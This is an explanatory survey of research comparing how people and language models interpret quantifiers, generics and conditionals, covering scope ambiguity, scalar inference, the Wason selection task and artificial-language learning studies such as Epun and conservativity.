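
Sentences with two quantifiers can have two meanings. "Every student read a book" could mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one particular book that all of them read. Linguists describe the difference in terms of scope, meaning which quantifier applies first:

- Surface scope: ∀x [student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y))]
- Inverse scope: ∃y [book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y))]

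The first formula, the surface reading, means that for every student x there is a book y that x read. The second, the inverse reading, means that there is a book y that every student x read. Suppose Ana read only *Emma*, Ben read only *Dracula* and Cleo read only *Ulysses*. Then the surface reading is true and the inverse reading is false. If all three read *Emma*, both readings are true.

Logic doesn't determine which meaning of an ambiguous sentence a speaker intended, so human judgement is the only available standard. To judge this, people rely partly on what they know about the world. In an example from *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024), "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" suggests many burgers, while "Every conference attendee attended a networking event" suggests one event.

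Kamath and colleagues collected 153 ambiguous sentences, mostly from law school admission puzzles, for which people had clearly preferred one reading. They gave each model a sentence and two statements, one for each reading, and asked which statement was more likely. A new group of 68 people chose the majority's reading 90% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 98% of the time and the largest Llama 2 model 88%, while smaller models were often close to guessing.

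As a check, Kamath and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentence and left only the two statements. GPT-4's score fell to 75%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. So some of its success came from knowing which statement was more plausible in general, but the sentence made a substantial difference. On a larger set of 837 sentences, GPT-4 scored 96% with the sentence and 72% without it, though it had helped write many of the new items.

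A second experiment tested whether models register that both readings are available. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can be followed by "He likes those two professors", which needs the same pair each time, or by "It's a different pair each time", which needs the pair to vary. Now take a control sentence that only allows the first reading, such as "There are two professors whom Bachi usually meets". A model that registers the ambiguity should favour the "same pair" continuation less strongly after the ambiguous sentence than after the control:

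P(same pair | ambiguous) / P(different pair | ambiguous) < P(same pair | control) / P(different pair | control)

Most of the larger models showed this pattern on over 80% of the items. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the size of the effect also correlated with people's ratings of how natural the continuations sounded (r = 0.62 on the original 29 items and 0.48 on a larger set of 110).

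Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, measured the surprisal of English and Chinese sentences after short stories that fit one of their two readings. For "Every child climbed a tree", people and most of the seven models preferred the surface reading, in which the children could climb different trees. For "A child climbed every tree", people again preferred the surface reading, in which a single child climbed all the trees, but most of the models that showed a clear preference favored the inverse reading, in which different children climbed different trees.

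Neither reading is more logical, so the models differed from people without making a logical error. The result is weak evidence about how a current chatbot would interpret these sentences, because the models were small or old (versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama). Surprisal after a story also depends on the words in the story, not only on whether the sentence is true of it.

### Whether "some" implies "not all"

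When people hear "Some boys play", they usually conclude that not all of them do. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score at recognising this inference. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored perfectly without being given the original sentence, so they must have relied on a prior expectation that "not all" was the intended answer.

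Test designers can reduce this problem by using more than one pair of words. People draw the inference more readily for some pairs than for others, a variation that linguists call scalar diversity. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a test limited to "some" and "all" may make models look better than they are.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on "some". It kept each model the same and varied only how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model was given a remark such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker thought that not all of them did. A "yes" shows the everyday interpretation of "some", and a "no" shows the literal one.

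Qwen3-8B gave the answer matching the everyday "not all" interpretation in 38.8% of cases without thinking and 1.1% with thinking. Kou and colleagues also cut off its written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. The share of "not all" answers rose from about 36% at the start of the reasoning to 52% after 128 tokens, then fell almost to zero by the end.

With thinking on, 30 of the 40 open models tested interpreted "some" or "or" significantly more literally. GPT-5's rate of everyday interpretations of "some" was about 21 points lower at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest. Exceptions included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rate rose by 9 points with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 21 points on yes-or-no questions but fell by 5 on questions with three options, none of which was "yes" or "no".

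Both interpretations are logical, so the models move away from people here without making logical errors. Some psychological experiments suggest that people move in the opposite direction when they have more time. In these experiments, adults took longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and they rejected it less often when hurried, which suggests that inferring "not all" from "some" takes extra effort. Other experiments have found no such delay. Kou and colleagues recruited no participants, so the contrast comes from comparing their models with earlier studies of people.

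Thinking didn't make the models worse at understanding speakers in general. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. An example of an indirect answer is "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", which the listener has to interpret as "no". The shift toward literal readings mainly affected "some" and "or", which logic textbooks define precisely.

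Training also seems to affect how models interpret "some". In the open model family OLMo 3, the rate of everyday interpretations when the model answered without thinking fell from 75.6% after pretraining to 39.7% after training on examples of written reasoning. When developers instead rewarded the pretrained model directly for correct mathematical answers, the rate was 78.2%. In another family, Tülu 3, most of the fall came from training on human or model preferences. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not always make a model more literal, and the effect depends on the order and content of the training stages.

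### "Most", "few" and the next word

Other tests measure whether a quantifier changes a model's predictions for the next word. After "Most postmen carry", "mail" is a sensible continuation and "oil" is not, but after "Few postmen carry", "mail" makes the sentence false. In 2022 Michaelov and Bergen tested this with 960 sentences from an earlier study of human readers' brain responses. They found that larger models did better with "most" but worse with "few". Such a decline in performance with model size is known as inverse scaling.

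Michaelov and Bergen counted a model as correct if it gave "oil" a higher probability than "mail" after "Few postmen carry". Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, argued that this test didn't measure understanding of "few". Gupta removed the quantifiers and repeated the calculation with "Postmen carry", and the graphs looked almost the same. As models grow, they get better at predicting that postmen carry mail, and this outweighs any effect of "few".

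Gupta instead kept the last word fixed and changed only the quantifier. "Mail" should be more surprising after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" should be less surprising. Larger models did better on this measure, but even the best, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A perfect model of English might not score much higher. "Few postmen carry oil" is true, but people rarely write it because nobody would expect many postmen to carry oil. A system that predicts what people write can fully understand "few" and still give "oil" a low probability in both sentences. The low scores show that "few" had little influence on these models' predictions, not that the models judged false sentences to be true. Asking models whether sentences are true would be a more direct test. The models in both studies date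 from 2022 or earlier.

A more recent approach is to show people and models pictures and ask which quantifier fits. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people in most of the languages tested order the words by quantity as "a few", "some", "many" and "most". OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, used the same order. GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many" and used "some" instead. Models without a reasoning mode mostly failed to follow the human order.

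In this task, the reasoning models were more human-like than the others, unlike in the tests of "some" and "not all". Choosing a quantifier for a picture depends on how speakers conventionally use these words, and no logical definition separates "some" from "many" at a particular number. GLM-4.6V also changed its choices between languages in ways that people didn't, preferring "a few" and "most" in Greek but "some" and "most" in Catalan.

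### Generalisations with exceptions

"Birds fly" looks like "All birds fly", but it is true even though penguins don't fly. Linguists call such sentences generics. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call this default reasoning.

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning with generic sentences, using 20 examples of each. A typical question was whether one can reasonably infer "David has a tail" from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". They also wrote versions with invented animals, such as "zarpies", so that the models couldn't rely on learned facts. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", so guessing would score 50%.

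On the 15 patterns with the least disputed answers, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and GPT-4 93.5%. Seven models scored near chance and three scored far below it. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the scores of the stronger ones by about 11 points on average, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In their written reasoning, some models treated "Birds fly" as if it had no exceptions, or required strict proof when the question was only about what was reasonable.

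Seven of the patterns contained a negation. In one, heavy blocks are generally on the table, A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. The reasonable conclusion is that B is on the table, because A being an exception is no evidence that B is one. The best models mostly handled the negation patterns well, though Claude 3 Opus did worse than usual on the blocks pattern. Weaker models were uneven. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well on four of the negation patterns and poorly on two others, so the word "not" was probably not the cause of its errors.

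The models did much worse when Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether the conclusion "deductively" followed. "Chuck is cute" does not strictly follow from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", because Chuck may be an exception. The models correctly answered "no" 25% of the time on average, compared with 80% correct when asked about reasonable inference. When the premise was "All cats are cute", so that the conclusion did follow, they correctly answered "yes" 75% of the time. Many models seem to have said "yes" to all three versions, so some of the high scores on the original question may reflect a tendency to agree.

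Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against experts' published judgements, not ordinary people's answers. Experts hold that if dogs are hairy and Fido is a three-legged dog, it is reasonable to infer that Fido is hairy, because the missing leg is irrelevant. But in experiments by Elio and Pelletier, people often resisted drawing a default conclusion about an individual they knew was an exception in some other respect. A model that agrees with the experts about Fido may therefore disagree with many ordinary people.

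## Tests of conditional reasoning against human judgements

"If" sentences with the same grammar can lead people to different conclusions. People who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you fifty euros" infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn, but people who hear "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" don't infer that there is no pizza if they aren't hungry. Linguists call the second kind a biscuit conditional, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them". Testing models on both sentences shows whether they interpret "if" according to the sentence's content.

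### Three readings of "if"

Write p for the first half of the sentence and q for the second. Each reading of "if" has its own truth conditions:

| Reading | "If p, q" is true when | What follows if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | p is false or q is true (¬p ∨ q) | nothing about q |
| Perfected ("only if") | p and q are both true or both false (p ↔ q) | q is false |
| Biscuit | q is true | q is true |

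When p is true, all three readings lead to q, so only cases where p is false can distinguish them. Suppose Paul has not mowed the lawn and John is not hungry. On the truth-table reading, we can't tell whether Paul got the money or whether there is pizza. On the perfected reading Paul didn't get the money, and on the biscuit reading there is pizza. People are expected to answer "no" about the money and "yes" about the pizza, which requires a different reading for each sentence.

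Many linguists think that the pizza sentence has the same literal meaning as any other conditional. On this view, the speaker claims only that there is pizza if John is hungry. Hearers assume that John's hunger doesn't affect what is in the oven, and that learning about one reveals nothing about the other, so they infer that there is pizza whether or not he is hungry.

### When people hear "only if"

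*Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* recounts that the linguists Geis and Zwicky described conditional perfection in 1971 with an example about mowing the lawn for five dollars. A common explanation resembles the one for why listeners infer "not all" from "some". Listeners assume the speaker would have mentioned washing the dishes if that also earned the money, so they conclude that mowing is the only way to earn it.

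That reasoning works only if other ways of earning the money are relevant to the conversation and the speaker knows about them. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, tested both conditions with videos of a woman pressing coloured buttons that played animal sounds only she could hear. She said that the blue button would play a dog barking. Participants were more likely to conclude that only the blue button did so when she had been asked which button played a dog than when she had been asked what the blue button would do, and also when she knew what all the buttons did. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Cariani and Rips found no effect of the question in 2023, though their participants could easily think of other ways for the result to come about, such as cheating on a test.

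Whether people read "if" as "only if" also depends on the kind of remark. Boukendour (2025), in *Discourse Conditions for Conditional Perfection*, argues that commitments such as promises reliably produce the "only if" reading, while advice tends not to. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* describes earlier work that also identified promises and threats as strong triggers. The lawn sentence is therefore close to a best case for this reading, and people would probably read many other conditionals this way less often.

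Evcen and Barner, in *Already Perfect*, argue that listeners first perfect a conditional, reading "if" as "only if", and fall back on the literal meaning when the context requires it. If so, "if" differs from "some", whose added meaning of "not all" takes extra time to reach, as several experiments suggest. People might then read a conditional more literally when they think about it longer, as many models do.

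### What 313 people and 25 models answered

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on both kinds of conditional in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They analysed answers from 313 native speakers, 76 to 81 per language. They also gave all the items to 25 models in October and November 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

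Each item had a short context, a distracting detail, a conditional and a question. In one item, the lawn has not been mowed, the flowers need watering, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question was whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. In another, John is not hungry, there is pasta in the fridge, and Mary says that if John is hungry there is pizza in the oven.

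The items came in three conditions:

- In true controls, the context made both halves true, so the expected answer was "yes".
- In false controls, the first half was true and the second false, so the expected answer was "no".
- In critical items, the first half was false and the context left the second open. Morosi and colleagues scored "no" as correct for ordinary conditionals and "yes" as correct for biscuit conditionals.

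People and models did about equally well on the controls. On the critical items, people gave the expected answer to ordinary conditionals more than 88% of the time and to biscuit conditionals about 57% of the time. Evcen and Barner had earlier found 82% and 58%. The models' odds of giving the expected answer were about 1/33 of people's (a log-odds coefficient of −3.50).

Averages hide what individual models did, as these results for the critical items show:

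| | Ordinary: "only if" answers | Biscuit: "there is pizza" answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | about 57% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 97.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 5.6% | 47.2% |

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table. Eight others, including Llama 3.3-70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, treated nearly every "if" as "if and only if", so they scored high on the lawn items and low on the pizza items. Falcon-7B, a small model, tended to answer "yes" to everything, which explains why it did better on the pizza items than on the lawn items, the reverse of the human pattern. Almost no model produced biscuit readings reliably, and the results barely differed between languages.

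Morosi and colleagues attribute these results to a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to rely on a sentence's form and literal meaning without fully using its context. In their account, models have this bias because they don't learn language by communicating in the real world. They connect it to an existing distinction between formal competence, which is mastery of a language's rules, and functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world.

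### What the scores measure

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the reading that Morosi and colleagues expected. On the biscuit items, about 43% of people's answers counted as errors. A model that always gave the expected answer, that there was pizza, would score 100% but agree with a randomly chosen human answer only about 57% of the time. Measuring how closely a model resembles people would require comparing the full distribution of its answers with theirs.

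Morosi and colleagues also sorted people's typed answers into "true", "false" and "undetermined", but models' answers only into "true" and "false". On the literal reading, "undetermined" is the correct reply to both critical items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that many models gave it. If the model had answered only "true" or "false", it would have claimed about 89% of the time that Paul got the money and denied about 97% of the time that there was pizza. No reading of "if" leads to that combination. More likely, the model said that it couldn't tell, and the researchers marked the reply as wrong.

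Models that answer "cannot tell" have followed the truth table correctly and have not drawn a false conclusion about Paul. These literal models still differ from people, most of whom said "no".

The wording of the question may have widened the gap. "Based on what Mary says" can mean "What would you assume after hearing Mary?" or "What do Mary's words strictly establish?", and a model trained on logic problems might favour the strict sense. In the false controls, if Paul has mowed the lawn, Mary's promise implies that he got the money, but the context states that he didn't. This conflict may be why people made more mistakes on the false controls than on the true ones.

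Morosi and colleagues also compared the accuracy of open and closed models, models trained for reasoning and general ones, and dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. None of these differences was significant, and every category averaged between 62.6% and 66.8%.

Those averages seem to include the controls, which make up 36 of the 54 conditional items in each language. A model that got every control right and every critical item wrong would score 66.7%. The comparison was therefore unlikely to detect a difference in how models handle the critical items.

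Grouping the models by how they read "if" gives a different result. Morosi and colleagues labelled GPT-4o-mini a reasoning model, although OpenAI released it as a chat model. Without it, seven of the ten reasoning models followed the truth table and one read "if" as "only if". Among the other fifteen models, five followed the truth table and seven read "if" as "only if". This is only suggestive with so few models, but it fits later evidence.

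### Reasoning training and literal answers

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four open reasoning models and three open models without reasoning training on 200 short arguments. Some were valid in textbook logic but sounded wrong, such as the argument from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". This is valid under the truth table for "if", because "2 + 2 equals 5" is false. The reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time.

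Two of the reasoning models had counterparts trained from the same starting model without the reasoning stage. When Ozeki and colleagues asked these counterparts to think step by step, they often agreed with everyday judgement more than the reasoning versions did. Because each pair shares the same pretraining, comparing the two models gives better evidence about reasoning training than comparing 25 unrelated models.

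Ozeki and colleagues also told the models to judge by common sense. On arguments where logic and everyday judgement conflict, they scored each model by subtracting the share of answers that matched everyday judgement from the share that matched logic. The instruction moved every model towards everyday judgement, but OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models only reached a score near zero, meaning their answers still matched logic about as often as everyday judgement. The answers counted as everyday judgement came from annotators with expertise in logic, and no ordinary participants took the test.

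These results fit poorly with the idea that models are literal because they lack contact with the world. The paired models shared the same pretraining text and lack of contact, yet reasoning training made a difference. The eight "only if" models also count against the idea, because that reading goes beyond the literal meaning. A narrower version of the claim is better supported, because most models read the lawn and pizza conditionals the same way, although their content called for different readings.

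People's judgements of a conditional also depend on whether its two halves are related. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), people and models rated the acceptability of conditionals whose first half made the second more likely, made it less likely, or was irrelevant to it. People gave clearly higher ratings when the first half supported the second, even when the probability of the second half given the first was the same. Most of the models took account of both probability and relevance, but relied on relevance less than people did.

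### Arguments from "if"

Perfection helps to explain some well-known human errors. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, asked people and models whether conclusions followed from premises like "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". They averaged the results over plain sentences and versions with "may" and "must":

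| Argument | Logically valid? | People correct | OpenAI o1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p, q; p; so q | yes | 90.1% | 100% |
| If p, q; not q; so not p | yes | 62.8% | 77.5% |
| If p, q; q; so p | no | 22.5% | 100% |
| If p, q; not p; so not q | no | 41.1% | 100% |

Reading "if" as "if and only if" makes all four arguments valid, and most people accepted the two that are logically invalid. But this reading can't be the whole explanation, because people accepted affirming the consequent (inferring p from q) about 78% of the time and modus tollens (inferring not-p from not-q), which is valid, only 63% of the time. It is probably easier to reason from a positive statement than from a negative one. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, rejected every invalid argument, unlike most of the people who took the test.

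### The four-card test

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of how people check a conditional. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to check the rule.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five got it right, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

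Familiar content makes the Wason selection task easier. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new versions of the task to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Participants and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so random guessing would succeed one time in six.

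On the Wason selection task, people did not do significantly better than guessing overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules and generally outscored people. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, like A and 4. The models made that mistake less often but were more likely to choose a card that made the first half of the rule false, like K. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the 2024 journal version, adds that Wason's participants still mostly failed after he warned them not to reverse the rule.

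Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer open models and 160 problems. Half the rules stated obligations or prohibitions, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood, and half were arbitrary. A model had to choose exactly the right cards, without knowing how many there were. These are some of the scores without worked examples:

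| Model | Obligation rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

All nine models, like people, did better on rules about social obligations than on arbitrary rules. Fewer than 10% of people usually solve the arbitrary version, whereas gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of those problems.

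Abe and colleagues also examined why models choose the wrong cards. Wason thought that people look for cases that confirm a rule. A later explanation, called matching bias, is that people choose the cards named in the rule and ignore any "not". The two explanations predict different choices for the rule that a vowel never has an even number behind it. Someone seeking confirmation would choose A and 7, while someone matching words would choose A and 4, which is correct for this rule. Matching bias therefore predicts that adding "not" to the second half of a rule makes the task easier.

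On the obligation rules, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could break the rule 55% of the time when neither half of the rule contained "not", and 95% of the time when only the second half did. Most of the other models had similar preferences, but the reasoning models did not follow this pattern on arbitrary rules.

Calling A and 7 the right answer assumes that "if" is the material conditional and that the rule concerns only the four cards. *From is to ought, and back* describes Oaksford and Chater's alternative, in which the rule means that an even number is likely given a vowel. On their account, people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about a general pattern. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, the 7 will almost certainly have a consonant behind it and reveal little. The 4 is more useful, because a vowel behind it would support the pattern. A model that chooses A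 and 7 every time may have learned the textbook solution to Wason's puzzle, in which case its choices are weak evidence of how it would check a general claim.

### Believable content in newer models

Lampinen and colleagues found the same influence of content in syllogisms, where both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found the effect with other rules of logic. The effect has nearly disappeared in some stronger models. Poddar and colleagues found that Llama 3.2-3B judged 82% of syllogisms correctly when logic agreed with belief and 35% when the two conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% and 99%.

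Everyday problems still produce similar mistakes in people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on causal reasoning. People averaged 71%, and small changes in wording often led both people and models to fail. The kinds of problem that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. Believability can thus have no effect on a model's answers to textbook syllogisms, while the model still makes human-like mistakes on problems that don't look like logic exercises.

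### "If" with "might" and "must"

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the material conditional as the standard for judging conditional inferences in English. They point out that it would make "No student will fail if she studies hard" imply that every student will study hard. They also give the example of a match that will light if struck. It doesn't follow that the match will light if soaked in water and then struck, but the material conditional makes that inference valid.

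Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on patterns of conditional inference, with 20 ordinary examples of each pattern and 20 that used invented words. Like people, the models largely refused to infer "if the match is soaked and struck, it will light" from "if the match is struck, it will light". This inference is valid for the material conditional, so the models were not interpreting "if" that way, at least when they answered quickly. On patterns whose validity or invalidity is uncontroversial, the best model, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 89.5%.

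The models did worse when conditionals contained "must" or another "if". Suppose the Lakers have an 80% chance of winning a tournament, the Warriors 15% and the Celtics 5%, with no other teams left. Two things are then true:

- It is certain that if the Warriors lose, then if the Lakers lose too, the Celtics win.
- The Warriors will probably lose, with a probability of 85%.

The usual rule for "if" would make it likely that if the Lakers lose, the Celtics win. But the Lakers lose in 20% of cases, and the Celtics win in only a quarter of those (5% of all cases). The models that did best on the other patterns all accepted this inference when answering without written reasoning. Holliday and colleagues conclude that models may extend a rule from simple sentences to complex ones where it fails.

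Some answers were also inconsistent. Suppose that if Fido isn't inside, he must be outside, and that it's not the case that he must be outside. It doesn't follow that he is inside, since perhaps nobody knows where he is. Many models accepted arguments of this form but rejected them when "he might not" replaced "it's not the case that he must". Yet they agreed that the two phrases are equivalent. The version with "not the case" looks more like the standard pattern "if p, q; not q; so not p", which may be why they accepted it.

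Holliday and colleagues compared the models' answers with experts' published judgements and did not test human participants. They acknowledge that ordinary people might also make errors.

The later work by Hasan and colleagues extended these tests to "probably" and used a stricter measure, the lower of a model's scores on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and questions whose correct answer was "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets zero, because it fails every question in the second group. Only 9 of their 29 models scored above chance on this measure. One invalid inference they tested goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". A roll of a die is probably above 2 and probably below 5, with a chance of 4 in 6 each, but the chance of both is only 2 in 6.

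Most models in that test answered without reasoning first, and reasoning makes a large difference on problems of this kind. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether models could follow a stated definition of "must". If "must" expresses certainty, "It must be raining" implies that it is raining. If it expresses a duty, "Drivers must stop at red lights" doesn't imply that they do. Andrieu and Sileo wrote pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different conditions on what necessity means or which things exist, so the correct answers were opposite. Without reasoning, four of the five recent models did worse than a baseline that used only the stated condition. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts.

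## What people learn when taught impossible rules and word meanings

The complaint that language models learn humanly impossible languages depends on there being languages people can't learn. Linguists and psychologists have tested whether there are by teaching people grammatical rules and word meanings that no known language has. People failed to learn some of them and learned others about as well as those found in real languages.

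### Epun

Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) describe in *Learning the impossible* how they taught an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Christopher was 31 and lived in an institution because he could not look after himself, but he could read and translate about sixteen languages. He scored between 42 and 75 on most tests of non-verbal intelligence, and in the normal range or above on verbal ones. Smith and colleagues took this to mean that his language faculty was intact but his general reasoning was weak. If so, he should fail to learn a rule that human language excludes, while people with ordinary reasoning might solve it like a puzzle.

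They taught him about once a month, mostly in writing, and gave the same lessons to four first-year linguistics students. Epun was mostly ordinary, but it had several rules that Smith and colleagues considered impossible:

- **Negation:** there was no word for "not". Putting the verb before the subject made a sentence negative, as if "Loves Ann Bob" meant "Ann doesn't love Bob".
- **Past tense:** the object moved to the front of the sentence, in addition to a past-tense prefix on the verb.
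- **Emphasis:** the ending "-nog", which worked like the stressed "did" in "The man did go", attached to the third word of the clause, whatever that word was.
- **Agreement:** after "he and I", the verb took the ending for "you" (singular).

The students made no mistakes with negation. Christopher got more than half of the negative sentences wrong when he first translated into Epun, even though Smith and colleagues had told him the rule. He improved with practice, but he never mastered the past tense. In one exercise he misplaced the object in all six sentences that should have started with it, and in the next he got all seven past-tense sentences wrong. Only one student had much trouble with the past tense.

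Nobody learned the counting rule. In a later summary, Smith and Tsimpli wrote that "not even the students could cope". Christopher usually attached "-nog" to the verb or left it out. The students, who had to work out the rule from examples, tried many ideas about which kinds of word took the ending and admitted they were baffled.

This is the best evidence from Epun for a limit on people's ability to learn counting rules, but it concerns which rules learners think to try. The students looked for a grammatical pattern because they were studying linguistics, and Smith and colleagues suspected that people with less training might have done better. Nobody tested whether the students could use the rule once they knew it.

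Christopher's word-order mistakes may have had little to do with the rules being impossible. Smith and colleagues also taught him Berber, a real language of North Africa, and nearly all their examples began with the verb. Only one of his first twenty translations into Berber began with the verb, because he mostly kept to English word order. He did the same in the Epun past tense. He also struggled with Epun's auxiliary verbs, which Smith and colleagues had modelled on English.

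Christopher did better than most of the students on one impossible rule. After "she and I", Epun verbs took the feminine ending for "they". Christopher used it correctly, while three of the four students used the ending for "we", as a real language would.

Smith and colleagues called their results complex and said that four students were too few for a statistical comparison. They also warned that linguists can be wrong about what is impossible, as the 1970s debate over languages that put the object first showed.

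### Negation by counting

Epun's counting rule was about emphasis. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues used one for negation. They taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the supposed principles of Universal Grammar. In the unreal Italian, the word "no" came after the third word of the sentence:

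- Affirmative: "Paolo mangia la pera" ("Paolo eats the pear").
- Real negative: "Paolo non mangia la pera".
- Unreal negative: "Paolo mangia la no pera".

The unreal rule applies whatever the third word is, so here it splits "the" from "pear". Later experiments with GPT-2 used a similar counting rule to mark verbs.

Musso and colleagues scanned the learners' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow. Their findings on accuracy, speed and brain activity point in different directions:

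- **Accuracy:** people learned the unreal Italian to a similar level as the real one, as Futrell and Mahowald point out.
- **Learning rate:** they also learned it about as fast.
- **Brain activity:** as learning went on, activity rose in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is important for grammar, but only for the real rules. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, it fell for the rules based on word position.

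The learners in this experiment did not fail, though people sometimes describe it as if they had. On its web page about artificial grammar, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences presents the experiment as evidence that people can learn a new language that follows the principles of natural grammar, but not one that breaks them. The learners' behaviour doesn't support that, so any evidence that the third-word rule for "not" is impossible has to come from the scans.

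The scans suggest that the learners handled the two kinds of rule differently. They may have used their language faculty for the real rules and treated the unreal ones as a puzzle, as Smith and colleagues expected ordinary adults to do with Epun. But this difference doesn't show that people can't learn the unreal rules. Activity in Broca's area isn't a clear sign of natural language either, since Petersson, Forkstam and Ingvar (2004), in *Artificial syntactic violations activate Broca's region*, found that it also responded when sentences broke the rules of an artificial grammar.

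### Conservativity

The case for impossible word meanings is in some ways stronger, because the pattern across languages is so regular. To find out whether every dog barks, you only need to check the dogs. Seals may bark too, but they make no difference. "Every dog barks" is therefore equivalent to "Every dog is a dog that barks", and the same goes for "some", "no" and "most". Linguists call this property conservativity. If A is the set that the noun names and B is the set that the rest of the sentence names, a quantifier Q is conservative when, for any A and B:

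Q(A, B) is true if and only if Q(A, A ∩ B) is true

Quantifiers that break this rule are easy to invent. In *New evidence for the unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers* (2022), Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou give the example "yreve", which is "every" backwards. "Yreve fish swim" would mean that everything that swims is a fish, so a single swimming dog would make it false. Their paper *The strength of a universal* uses "equi", where "equi fish swim" means that there are exactly as many fish as swimmers.

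Most possible quantifiers are not conservative. Suppose there are only two objects and two sets, A and B. Each object can be in both sets, only in A, only in B, or in neither, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible situations. A quantifier is either true or false in each situation, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible quantifiers. A conservative quantifier has the same truth value whether an object is only in B or in neither set. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 situations to distinguish and 2⁹ = 512 quantifiers, fewer than 1% of the total. As far as linguists know, the determiners of every language, meaning words like "every" and "most" that combine with a noun, are conservative.

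"Only" isn't a determiner, because it can go with almost any part of a sentence, as in "She only barked" or "only on Tuesdays". So it isn't an exception to the rule that determiners are conservative, although the truth of "Only dogs bark" depends on whether anything else barks. *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics* (2026) also considers a weaker universal, on which a determiner may be conservative with respect to either of its two sets. "Only" would satisfy it, because the truth of "Only dogs bark" depends just on the things that bark.

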